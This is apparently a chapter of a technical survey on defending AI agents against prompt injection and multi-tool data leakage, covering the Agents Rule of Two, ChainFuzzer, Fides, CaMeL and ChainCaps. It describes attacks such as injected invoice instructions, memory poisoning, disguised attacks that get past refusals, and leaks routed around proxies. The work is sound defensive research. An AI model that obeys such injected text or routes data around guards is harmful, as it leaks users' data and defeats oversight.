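The model bases each tool call on everything in its context, so a sentence in an email it read at nine can influence a payment it prepares at noon in the same session. Counting the properties of each call separately would therefore be useless. In the payroll theft, the assistant reads an email, reads a file and sends a message, and no single step has more than two of the properties.

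The session is a sensible unit for the count, because injected text can directly steer only the calls that the model makes while that text is in its context. A count over the agent's whole working life would be too strict, because it would forbid an assistant from browsing the web on Monday and preparing payments on Tuesday, even if nothing it read on Monday remained in its context.

Meta allows the properties to change during a session if the change breaks the path of an attack. An agent might start with A and C, doing research on the open web, and then gain access to internal systems at the moment it loses the ability to communicate externally. The switch has to be one-way because text from the web stays in the agent's context. If the agent could communicate externally again, that text could cause it to leak the company's data.

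Many agents, though, keep notes from one session to the next. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives the example of an invoice with a hidden rule to send a copy of every invoice to an attacker. If the agent stores the rule in its memory, it can follow it in later sessions without reopening the invoice, and the rule may then look like trusted guidance. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested attacks of this kind on two agent systems and four models, and all remained vulnerable to some of them. Some models refused to carry out an instruction but still left it in their memory files, where a later session or a weaker model could follow it. If any earlier session with property A could write to a memory file, loading that file at the start of a new session should count as reading untrusted input.

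### Counting pairs for the office assistant

To apply the rule to the office assistant, somebody has to label its seven tools. These labels are reasonable:

| Tool | A: untrusted input | B: sensitive access | C: state change or outward communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read inbox | yes | yes | |
| Fetch web page | yes | | yes |
| Read payroll file | | yes | |
| Send email | | | yes |
| Add supplier | | yes | yes |
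| Prepare payment | | yes | yes |
| Release payment | | yes | yes |

The inbox is both untrusted and private because it holds mail from strangers as well as the manager's own. Fetching a web page is outward as well as untrusted because the requested address can carry data out.

No single tool has all three properties, but nine of the 21 pairs that can be made from the seven tools do. Five of those pairs combine the inbox with web fetching, sending, or one of the three payment tools. The other four combine web fetching with the payroll file or one of the payment tools. The proportion rises with larger selections, and 92 of the 127 non-empty sets of tools have all three properties. The largest set that lacks at least one property has five tools, everything except the inbox and web fetching.

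The bookkeeping role passes this test because it has no tool that reads strangers' text, but it would fail if the administrator let it read the inbox. The correspondence role fails on its own because it can read the inbox, use the web and send mail. Keeping the payroll out of that role protects the payroll, but a stranger's email can still make the assistant forward the manager's private correspondence.

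Meta describes three fixes for an almost identical agent called Email-Bot. The developer can let it process mail only from trustworthy senders, which removes A. The developer can run it somewhere with no sensitive data, which removes B but also makes an email assistant much less useful. Or the developer can let it send new messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which removes C. For the office assistant, this last fix would also have to cover web fetching. In Meta's example of a travel assistant, the agent may visit web addresses that come from trusted sources, but not ones it has constructed itself.

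The count depends heavily on the labels. Each row below makes one change to the table of tools and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Pairs with all three properties |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Count only data theft, as in the trifecta, so the payment tools have no label | 3 |
| Treat the inbox as trusted, because a filter admits only known senders | 5 |
| Treat web fetching as no longer outward, because the guard fixes the addresses | 7 |
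| Treat the firm's mail account as a sensitive system | 10 |
| Treat "add supplier" as untrusted too, because it returns text the supplier wrote | 13 |

The drop from nine to three in the second row is the difference between the trifecta and Meta's rule. All six missing pairs join a source of strangers' text to a payment tool. In the last row, "add supplier" has all three properties by itself, so every pair that includes it fails. A small update that makes the tool display the supplier's own description of its business could cause this, and probably nobody would think of the update as a change to permissions.

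### Objections to the Rule of Two

Willison liked the rule but raised a problem. Meta's diagram labeled each combination of two properties "safe", but an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can write and communicate freely only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

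The reply saves the rule but makes it depend on correct labels. Web fetching and sending email together have A and C, so the pair passes under the original labels. A malicious web page could still make the assistant send fake invoices to every customer from the firm's own address. Under Ayzenberg's reading, the pair fails only if somebody has recognized that the mail account is a sensitive system (the row with ten pairs), which requires the developer to foresee the harm.

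Combining only B and C can also cause damage. In a bookkeeping session with no outside text, an agent can still pay 48,000 euros instead of 4,800. Meta says the rule does not address an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

A more practical complaint is that most of the agents people want need all three properties. An assistant is of little use if it can't read incoming mail, can't see the manager's files or can't send anything. Two things reduce the problem: the rule restricts only unsupervised sessions, and developers can often narrow a property instead of removing it. For example, an assistant that may write freely to twenty known suppliers but nobody else is still useful. Meta concedes that some uses remain hard to fit into the rule, such as background processes, where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. The rule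 prohibits these from having all three properties without supervision, and somebody then has to decide whether the convenience is worth the risk.

The labels are also coarse. An email from the firm's accountant gets the same label as one from a stranger, and the payroll gets the same label as the staff lunch menu. One solution is to label each grant together with its conditions, as the repairs to Email-Bot do, so that "send email to known suppliers" and "send email to anyone" get different labels. This requires a guard that can check arguments, and it gives the administrator more labels to maintain. The coarse labels are simple enough for a developer to apply on paper before writing any code, which is probably when they are most useful.

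### ChainFuzzer's count of multi-tool vulnerabilities

Labels show which combinations could be dangerous. In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how many dangerous chains actually run in existing software. They tested each of 20 popular open-source agent applications, which had 998 tools in total, in three stages.

1. ChainFuzzer searches the tools' source code for sinks of five kinds: running a system command, running program code, making a network request, querying a database and filling in a template. A tool counts only if its inputs can influence what reaches the sink. The program then works backwards to find other tools whose output could end up there, either directly or through a stored file or record, and a language model discards chains that no plausible task would produce. This left 199 sink tools and 2,388 candidate chains.
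2. A language model writes a request that should lead the agent through the chain. If the agent strays from it, the model compares what happened with the intended sequence and repairs the request. A request counts as stable once the agent has followed the whole chain five times in a row, and 2,213 requests passed.
3. ChainFuzzer plants an attack, either in the user's request or in material that a tool reads, and checks whether it takes effect at the sink. If the agent's model refuses, the program disguises the attack by splitting it up, encoding it or changing its format.

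Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 needed more than one tool. When they switched off the search for chains, ChainFuzzer found only the 63 that needed a single tool. A tester who examined each tool separately would have missed more than four fifths of the total.

The ratio is a weaker guide to how much broken code there is. The 365 vulnerabilities involve only 199 sink tools, so many of them must be different routes into the same tool. Tightening one sink can therefore close several routes, and Wu and colleagues recommend starting there, for example by replacing a free-form command with a fixed template.

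The experiment also shows what agents can be led to do, which may differ from what they usually do. In a sample of 200 chains, the first drafts of the requests got the agent through the intended chain only 27% of the time. In another sample, undisguised attacks succeeded 18% of the time and disguised ones 89%. Of the 365 vulnerabilities, 225 depended on a malicious user, which matters for a company whose agent serves the public but much less for a small office where the manager is the only user. The manager should worry about the other 140, which came from outside content. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, and a newer model might refuse more of the attacks, but the weakness in the tools would remain.

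ChainFuzzer looked for text that travels from an attacker into vulnerable code. It did not look for the simpler theft in which an agent reads a private file and emails it to someone, so its count and the office assistant's nine pairs measure different dangers.

### What cannot be computed in general

Testing finds some chains and labels flag others, but an administrator would like a guarantee. That would require answering Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 question of whether O'Hara could get at file X in any way. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

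Their model consists of an access matrix and a finite list of commands. A command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, changes the matrix. It can add or remove rights and create or delete rows and columns. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right *r* leaks if some sequence of commands puts *r* into a cell that did not contain it before. The safety problem is to decide, given the commands and a starting matrix, whether *r* can leak.

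The proof shows that such a matrix can imitate a Turing machine, an idealized computer with an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a row and a column. The rights in the cell where they cross record the symbol on that square and, if the machine is reading there, its current state. An "own" right links each square to the next. Commands carry out the machine's steps and create a new row and column whenever it needs more tape. If *r* is the right that stands for the halting state, it leaks exactly when the machine halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a machine halts, so none can decide in every case whether *r* leaks. According to Purdue University's lecture notes, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the problem stays undecidable even if commands can add rights but not remove them.

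Researchers have since proved similar results about agents. *SoK* (2025) shows that no program can determine, for an arbitrary agent, whether it will always stay within a fixed set of permissions. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no algorithm can predict whether a language model coupled to a general-purpose computer will run some equivalent of a given dangerous program. With limits on context and running time, the question becomes decidable but is PSPACE-complete, so in practice the known methods take far too long on large cases. They also prove that individually safe agents can be unsafe together.

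These theorems mean that no one can predict for every possible agent whether it will try to release a payment it has no permission for, but a guard can easily refuse the call when the agent makes it. The 1976 result is more troubling for permission design because it concerns the permissions themselves. A guard that enforces each one perfectly can still let a right spread to a principal who was never meant to have it.

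Restricting the commands can make the safety problem decidable, though it leaves less flexibility in how rights can change. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman found that the problem is decidable if each command makes only a single elementary change. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof that this case belongs to the complexity class NP, and corrected it. In 1976, according to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which rights can spread only by a few fixed rules for taking and granting them, and the time needed to check safety grows only in proportion to the system's size. In Sandhu's 1992 model, every subject and object has a permanent type, and safety is decidable if rights are never removed and no chain of creations leads from a type back to itself.

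The office's setup is simple enough that the assistant's possible permissions are decidable. None of its seven tools creates a principal or edits a grant, and only "add supplier" changes what another grant covers, so the administrator can list on one page everything the assistant could come to be permitted to do. Such a list is no longer possible if the assistant can connect itself to new servers, or create subagents and decide what they may do.

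## Tracking data from one tool to the next

The Agents Rule of Two labels tools, so an unsupervised assistant that can read strangers' mail, open the payroll and send email breaks the rule even if it never emails payroll data. A guard that tracks the data can instead leave all three tools on and block only emails that contain salaries. It needs a limit on how each piece of data can be used as soon as the data enters the system, and a way to work out a new limit whenever a tool or model makes something from that data.

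### Information-flow labels

Security researchers call this approach information-flow control, and Dorothy Denning published its standard mathematical form in 1976. Each piece of data has a label. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether an outsider could have written it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, an agent system from Microsoft that uses both kinds of label.

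The simplest useful confidentiality label is a list of permitted readers. Only people who may read both *x* and *y* may read something made from the two:

readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If the owner and the accountant may read the payroll, and the owner and the staff may read the holiday rota, only the owner may read a report that draws on both. Integrity works similarly. A result is trusted only if all its inputs are, so one sentence from a stranger makes the whole report untrusted.

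The guard then checks the labels before each call. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if both the decision to make the call and the call's arguments came from trusted data. It allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. Costa and colleagues point out that checking recipients does not prevent prompt injection, because a stranger can still cause the assistant to send a message. But the stranger cannot make it send the payroll to anyone who isn't permitted to read it.

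### How Fides hides untrusted text

These rules would soon paralyse an ordinary agent. Once the assistant has read one email from a stranger, its whole context is untrusted, and the guard refuses every payment for the rest of the session. Fides avoids this by keeping the email out of the context. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context has, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and Fides fills in the contents when it makes the call. Forwarding three emails to the accountant takes two calls:

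```
read_emails(number=3)
send_message(to="accountant", message=#read_emails_0)
```

If the task requires a summary, the planning model calls a second, "quarantined" model to write one. The quarantined model reads the emails but has no tools, and its output goes into another variable. Willison proposed this split in 2023. An injected instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but it cannot make the planning model call a different tool.

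Sometimes the plan depends on what the emails contain, as when the owner asks the assistant to create a calendar entry if anyone has requested a meeting. Fides lets the planning model query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no. A policy can allow the agent to act on that answer even though it came from untrusted text, because a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. The planning model can also read the variable's full contents, but its own context then becomes untrusted.

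Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee called explicit secrecy. For any given sequence of calls, changing the confidential data cannot change what an outsider can observe. It does not cover the agent's choice of which sequence to run. If the agent books a lawyer only when the payroll shows an underpayment, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the payroll, and comparing several runs would confirm it. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that rules this out, but it would in effect forbid the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading anything secret.

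### What Fides costs

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the model. An ordinary agent without label checks allowed 152 attacks to succeed. The benchmark scored three attacks as successful against Fides with its checks on, but the researchers inspected them and counted none as successes. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against Fides, so hiding text in variables did not stop every attack by itself.

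The zero result depends on very good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a fair way to test whether the guard enforces its labels, but an office would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

The protection was expensive in completed work. The table gives the percentage of legitimate tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

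| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Some tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or opened data that it did not need. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other tasks failed because the policy worked as intended. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. The file is untrusted, so the guard refuses the payment. A better model cannot fix this, and an office that receives its invoices by email would have the same problem every day.

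Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this comparison is unfair to label checks. Companies rarely let an unprotected agent make payments without a person approving each one, and the usual scores don't count that work. With o3-mini as the model, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. An agent that used labels and asked only when a call failed its check needed about 32, and Fides needed about 19. All three completed similar numbers of tasks. Labels therefore save labour, at least for firms that would otherwise have reviewed every payment.

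### CaMeL: writing the plan first

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates the two models more strictly. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, before any tool has run. An interpreter then executes the program. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send the accountant the total of Harlow Print's latest invoice. In simplified form, the plan would be:

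```
mail  = read_inbox(sender="Harlow Print")
total = quarantined_model("Find the invoice total", mail)
send_email(to="accountant", body=total)
```

An instruction hidden in the invoice can corrupt `total`, but it cannot add a line to the program or change the recipient. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's calls stay within a plan shaped only by trusted information. If the plan contains a conditional, untrusted data can still determine which branch runs.

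A fixed plan does not protect the values that pass through it. If the program had to look up the accountant's address in an email, a forged email could supply the wrong one. CaMeL therefore attaches "capabilities" to every value, which record the value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call based on its arguments and their capabilities. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs, so that an agent does not spend an hour on a plan whose last step the policy will deny.

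CaMeL's drawbacks come largely from having its privileged model plan without seeing any tool output. The model has to write code that handles this output, so developers must document the exact form of everything each tool returns. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code to AgentDojo and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 legitimate tasks. The paper's own competing system completed 59.

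CaMeL reduces task completion less for newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which a main agent delegates work to four specialists. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The tests applied no policies to the values, so these figures measure only the effect of the fixed plan.

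They also found that CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent does not extend to a team of agents. In their demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague named Julie. A database agent returns the applicants' details, which include an attacker's instruction. The main agent's planning model never sees this text, but its program pastes the summary into a request to a notification agent. The notification agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model follows the attacker's instruction and emails the data to an outside address. The attack succeeds even though all three agents run CaMeL correctly. The proposed repair gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9%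 with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the repair.

### ChainCaps: a list of permitted destinations

ChainCaps, the proposal by Jiang and colleagues for stopping permission laundering, works without changes to the agent, whereas Fides and CaMeL require developers to rebuild it around hidden variables or a prewritten program. ChainCaps is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its Model Context Protocol servers, so every call and result passes through it. It gives each value a budget, the set of sinks the value may still reach.

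A permission to use a sink is a pair *s* = (*op*, *scope*), such as (send email, {accountant}). One permission is weaker than another if it names the same operation with a narrower scope:

(*op*₁, *σ*₁) ≼ (*op*₂, *σ*₂) exactly when *op*₁ = *op*₂ and *σ*₁ ⊆ *σ*₂

A budget that contains a permission also contains every weaker one, so data that may go to anyone may go to the accountant. For each tool and source, an administrator writes a description called a manifest, which supplies three things:

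- Init(*o*), the budget of data that comes from source *o*
- Exec(*t*), the kinds of sink that tool *t* can use
- Pass(*t*), the widest budget that the output of tool *t* may have

When tool *t* turns the values *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ into a new value *y*, the proxy computes:

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

When the agent wants to call tool *t* with arguments *a*, the proxy works out the exact sink that the call needs, Req(*t*, *a*), and the set *D*(*a*) of values that contributed to the arguments. It allows the call only if:

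Req(*t*, *a*) ∈ *B*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*(*a*)

### The payroll and the web page

Suppose the owner wants to know how the firm's salaries compare with published ones. The agent may show the payroll to the owner or send it to the accountant, and it may send the web page with the published figures to anyone. A summarizing tool combines the two, and its manifest adds no further limits.

| | Show to owner | Email to accountant | Email to Harlow Print |
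|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll file | yes | yes | no |
| Web page | yes | yes | yes |
| Limit of the summarizing tool | yes | yes | yes |
| Summary | yes | yes | no |

The summary has a "yes" only where all three rows above it do. The assistant can email it to the accountant, but the proxy refuses to send it to Harlow Print, a supplier. A single message addressed to both also fails, because its scope is wider than the accountant alone. Translating the summary or pasting it into a letter doesn't lift the restriction, because each step can only remove permissions. If the administrator wanted drafts from the summarizing tool to stay on screen until somebody had read them, a Pass set containing only "show to owner" would also block the email to the accountant.

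Budgets can also limit what text from strangers may influence. If the administrator leaves payments out of the initial budget for incoming mail, the agent can't use anything derived from an email as an argument to a payment. This prevents it from paying forged invoices that arrive by email, but also from paying genuine ones.

### The non-amplification theorem

Jiang and colleagues prove that a chain of tools cannot give data a destination that its sources lacked. Let *O*(*a*) be the set of original sources that contributed, directly or through other values, to the arguments *a*. If ChainCaps allows the call without a special release, then:

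Req(*t*, *a*) ∈ Init(*o*) for every *o* in *O*(*a*)

The proof begins at the source, where a value's budget equals the source's initial budget. Each later step takes an intersection, which can remove permissions but never add them. So however long the chain, a derived value's budget lies inside the initial budget of every source behind it. The proxy allows the call only if the sink is in the budgets of all contributing values, so an allowed sink is also in the initial budget of every source.

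The theorem assumes that the proxy observes every movement of data and can identify every value that contributed to a call. It also takes the manifests as given. If Init for the payroll includes Harlow Print by mistake, ChainCaps will allow the email and the theorem will still hold.

Jiang and colleagues argue that budgets suit this better than labels. With *m* independent kinds of sink there are 2^*m* possible sets of permitted sinks, so a system with one label per set would need 1,024 labels for ten kinds, whereas a budget needs ten bits. This is an argument against simple scales such as public, internal and secret. It matters less for Fides, whose reader lists are already sets and combine by intersection, as budgets do. ChainCaps also takes the operation into account, so an administrator can allow someone to see the payroll on screen but not receive it by email.

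### Why one context forces caution

In the worked example, a separate tool wrote the summary, so the proxy could track what went into it. More often the agent's own model writes the text, and the proxy cannot track which parts of the context the model used. Suppose the assistant has read the payroll and the owner then asks it to tell Harlow Print that the payment will arrive on Friday. The message probably won't draw on the payroll, but the model could write that the invoice comes to half of what the firm pays its designer, and no search for copied figures would catch that.

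ChainCaps therefore keeps a budget for the whole context, *B*ctx, and intersects it with the budget of each item that enters. Whatever the model writes afterwards gets this reduced budget. Once the payroll is in the context, the assistant can write only to the accountant, and the proxy blocks even the harmless note to Harlow Print. When Jiang and colleagues removed this precaution, the share of attacks that ChainCaps blocked on recorded runs fell by 7 percentage points.

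The precaution can block legitimate work in long sessions. On a set of difficult but legitimate tasks, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45%. Resetting the context budget at the start of each task lowered this to 20%, but that is safe only if the agent also starts with an empty context. Costa and colleagues mention a less drastic method from earlier research, in which software looks for the messages that influenced an answer, has the model rewrite the answer from those messages alone, and gives the new answer their less restrictive label. Fides itself uses hidden variables, which keep the payroll out of the planning model's context until the model inspects them.

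### The test of ChainCaps

Jiang and colleagues wrote 82 tasks, of which 56 were attacks and 26 were ordinary work such as compiling reports and sending approved messages. Five models attempted each task three times with ChainCaps and three times without it.

| Model | Attack success without | Attack success with | Ordinary tasks completed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
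| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Without ChainCaps, every model completed all the ordinary tasks, so adding it lowered completion by at most 4 percentage points. That is a far smaller drop than with Fides or CaMeL, but the tests are not comparable. Jiang and colleagues designed their own tasks, wrote careful manifests for them, and used only 26 ordinary tasks. The attacks concentrate on chains of tools, so their success rates without ChainCaps do not show how often agents leak data in normal use.

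The attacks that still succeeded mostly moved data in ways the proxy could not detect. An agent might write a script that runs later, or pass data between commands inside a shell. To the proxy, either appears as one call to one tool. Jiang and colleagues suggest also monitoring the operating system or the network.

The ChainCaps paper also compares its method with others by replaying recorded runs. On the runs from GPT-5.1, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of attacks, while Fides-style labels blocked 16.1%. The comparison used a simplified model with one label per value instead of Fides itself, so it shows that simple labels miss many attacks, but not that ChainCaps beats Fides.

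### Dependence on tool descriptions

The quality of the manifests made the largest difference in the whole study.

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

Naive manifests were worse in both respects, letting most attacks through and blocking half of the legitimate work. An administrator therefore could not take complaints about blocked work as a sign of tight security. The percentages would fit a set of only eleven attacks, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

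Even a competent administrator could get a manifest wrong. If the administrator described fetching a web page as only reading, for example, the proxy would never check the addresses. ChainCaps includes a program that looks for common errors, such as a scope that covers everything or a source with no budget. It also guesses from names and descriptions whether unfamiliar tools are sinks, and blocks calls to any that seem to be. In the researchers' collection, it identified every sink but raised many false alarms. Neither precaution helps against a server that conceals what its tool does.

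A checklist recovered most of the protection, which is encouraging for firms without a security department. But somebody has to describe each new tool and revise the description when the tool changes. Fides and CaMeL also require this kind of work, since Fides needs labels on its data and CaMeL needs documented return values.

### Releasing restricted data

Sometimes restricted data has to go out. An employee applying for a mortgage may ask the firm to send a bank a letter confirming her salary, although the bank is not in the payroll data's budget. Deliberately lifting a restriction like this is called declassification. ChainCaps requires a signed token for it, which works once, for one sink and for data with one particular history. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents with limited permissions. That system also ties each release to the exact contents, so nobody can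 substitute a different letter after the owner has approved one. It cannot control what the bank does with the letter afterwards.

Each release requires somebody to make a decision that the theorem does not cover. If the owner approves the wrong letter, no later check will catch the mistake. The alternative is to widen the payroll's initial budget to include banks, which saves the owner's time but allows every future session to send the whole payroll to a bank.

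The corresponding step for integrity is endorsement, in which a person declares untrusted data to be trustworthy. The two steps need separate decisions because a document can be genuine and still secret. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of agents and information flow, endorsing a password makes it trusted but leaves it just as confidential. Endorsement also has no effect if untrusted data led the program to request it, so a stranger's email cannot cause its own endorsement.

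Endorsement can save a lot of work. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential call, and a person can either approve all ten calls or endorse the email once. Their agent, Prudentia, chooses which to request and takes the policies into account when planning. With o4-mini, it needed about 19 human decisions, compared with about 37 for Fides, and completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for Fides. The count assumes that the person always decides correctly. If the person endorsed an email containing a hidden eleventh instruction, the agent could carry that out too.

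Kolluri and colleagues deliberately gave Prudentia no equivalent way to declassify. They argue that whether to release private data depends on the situation, so a person should judge each message instead of declaring the payroll public for the rest of the task.

Another design reduces how often anyone needs a release. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its actions in Scala, a programming language, and receives secret data inside a sealed container. The agent can run a calculation on the contents, such as an average salary, only if the compiler can establish that the calculation does nothing except return a result. That result stays sealed, and the agent does not have permission to open it. The assistant could therefore prepare the whole salary comparison without its main model reading a salary, and the owner would open only the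 finished report.

Fides's yes-or-no answers can also release small amounts of restricted information, if the policy allows them through where it would block the full text. One answer about a salary reveals little, but thirteen well-chosen answers can identify one figure among 8,192. Fides's labels do not record how much has already been released, because combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label.

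## What a check on each single call cannot see

A guard that checks each yes-or-no answer about a salary separately cannot detect when the answers together reveal the figure. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, argue that this problem is general. They call it compositional authorization failure when every step passes its own check but the agent's conduct as a whole breaks the policy for the job.

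In their account, such a policy has five parts. The agent should stay within the user's task, keep data from forbidden sources out of its outputs, and use delegated authority only after a fresh check. Its disclosures should stay within what the user consented to, both individually and in total. They should also depend only on information that the agent's purpose entitles it to use. A guard can check the first four parts from a sufficiently detailed record of one run (everything the agent does on one task). Detecting a violation of the fifth requires comparing runs, because no single run shows it.

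### Disclosures that add up

Suppose the office assistant can also read the manager's calendar, and the manager lets it tell Harlow Print which hours are free. The manager doesn't want the supplier to learn the whole week's schedule, so the limit is five hours. The assistant sends three messages.

| Message | Free hours newly revealed | Guard that checks each message alone | Running total | Guard that keeps the total |
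|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | allow | 2 | allow |
| Second | 2 | allow | 4 | allow |
| Third | 2 | allow | 6 | refuse |

If *d*ₜ is the amount that message *t* newly reveals and *L* is the limit, the second guard allows message *n* only if:

*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ ≤ *L*

The arithmetic is simple, but someone has to decide what to count. *PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a cloud-hosted model plan work on private files while seeing only an outline of them. The system keeps a running total of points for what has been revealed about each file or other object. Revealing an object's general type adds 0.5 points, and revealing a link to another object adds 3, because links make an object much easier to identify. Each fact counts only once, and a local guard blocks any release that would take the total over the object's threshold. The paper presents this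 as a practical rule and does not claim that it limits everything an observer could infer.

Pandey and colleagues tested cumulative limits on a calendar task with two models that called tools themselves. Each model made 60 attempts under each guard. Every call was permissible on its own.

| Guard | Qwen3-30B, runs over the limit | Gemma-4, runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
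| Compares each call with the declared purpose | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Sums the disclosures | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. Comparing each call with the purpose achieved little because telling someone about a free hour fits the purpose of arranging a meeting, however many hours the agent has already revealed. The guard that sums disclosures also blocked none of the harmless runs in two control sets of 60. Its perfect score is unsurprising because it enforces the limit that the test measures, and Pandey and colleagues claim only that it works as designed. The results without a guard are more informative. One model broke the limit in over a third of its runs and Gemma-4 never did, so a firm that tested only Gemma-4 might conclude that it needed no limit. The task was artificial, so neither rate shows how often agents would break the limit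 in an office.

A running total has to start with the first message. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) measured how many protected values leaked in 20-turn conversations. In one group of tests, the average per conversation rose from 0.02 after the first turn to 0.32 after the last, but 188 of the 311 disclosures happened between the first turn and the third. A guard that started counting only when a conversation looked suspiciously long would miss most of them.

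### What a guard can enforce from one run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines what a monitor can enforce if it follows a program step by step and stops it before it breaks a rule. The paper covers most of the mechanisms in operating systems, including firewalls. It shows that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. These are rules whose every violation includes an identifiable bad event, after which nothing the program does can undo the violation.

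One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to store whether the program has read a file yet. It allows everything before the first read and refuses every attempt to send afterwards. Ordinary access control is also a safety property, because the bad event is the forbidden call itself. The manager's five-hour limit is one too, and its bad event is the message that takes the total to six hours. An administrator can run several such monitors together to enforce all of their rules at once.

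*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) later refined this account by separating the actions a monitor can stop from those it can only observe. The office's guard can hold an outgoing email, for example, but may be unable to stop a stranger's email from arriving. A rule for the assistant therefore has to work by blocking the assistant's own calls.

These monitors cannot detect information flow. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a single run does not show that. Schneider observes that monitors sold as preventing information flow enforce a stricter rule, which blocks the leak along with some harmless behaviour. The ban on sending after reading and ChainCaps's budget for the whole context are both rules of this kind.

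### The calendar example

Pandey and colleagues illustrate the gap with a manager's scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when a slot is busy but not why. Slots 10 and 11 are free, and another slot is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 when the busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when it holds a confidential interview. Both offers are accurate, and neither mentions an interview. But a colleague who has noticed the pattern can infer from an offer of slot 11 that the manager is interviewing someone.

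To define the violation exactly, let *t* stand for one run of the assistant:

- low(*t*) is the declared purpose and the other ordinary inputs, such as the request for a meeting.
- hi(*t*) is the sensitive context that the assistant can read, here the full calendar.
- *D*(hi(*t*)) is the part of that context that the purpose allows it to use, here whether each slot is free or busy.
- obs(*t*) is what the assistant discloses.
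- *α*(obs(*t*)) is the part of the disclosure that matters to the policy, such as the slots offered, the recipient and any reason given.

A set of runs *S* obeys the purpose rule if, for every *t* and *t′* in *S*:

low(*t*) = low(*t′*) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t′*)) ⇒ *α*(obs(*t*)) = *α*(obs(*t′*))

If two runs start from the same request and the same authorized information, they must disclose the same things. The two scheduling runs break this rule because they share both but offer different slots. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) similarly defines a leak as a pair of runs in which an attacker does the same things but observes different results.

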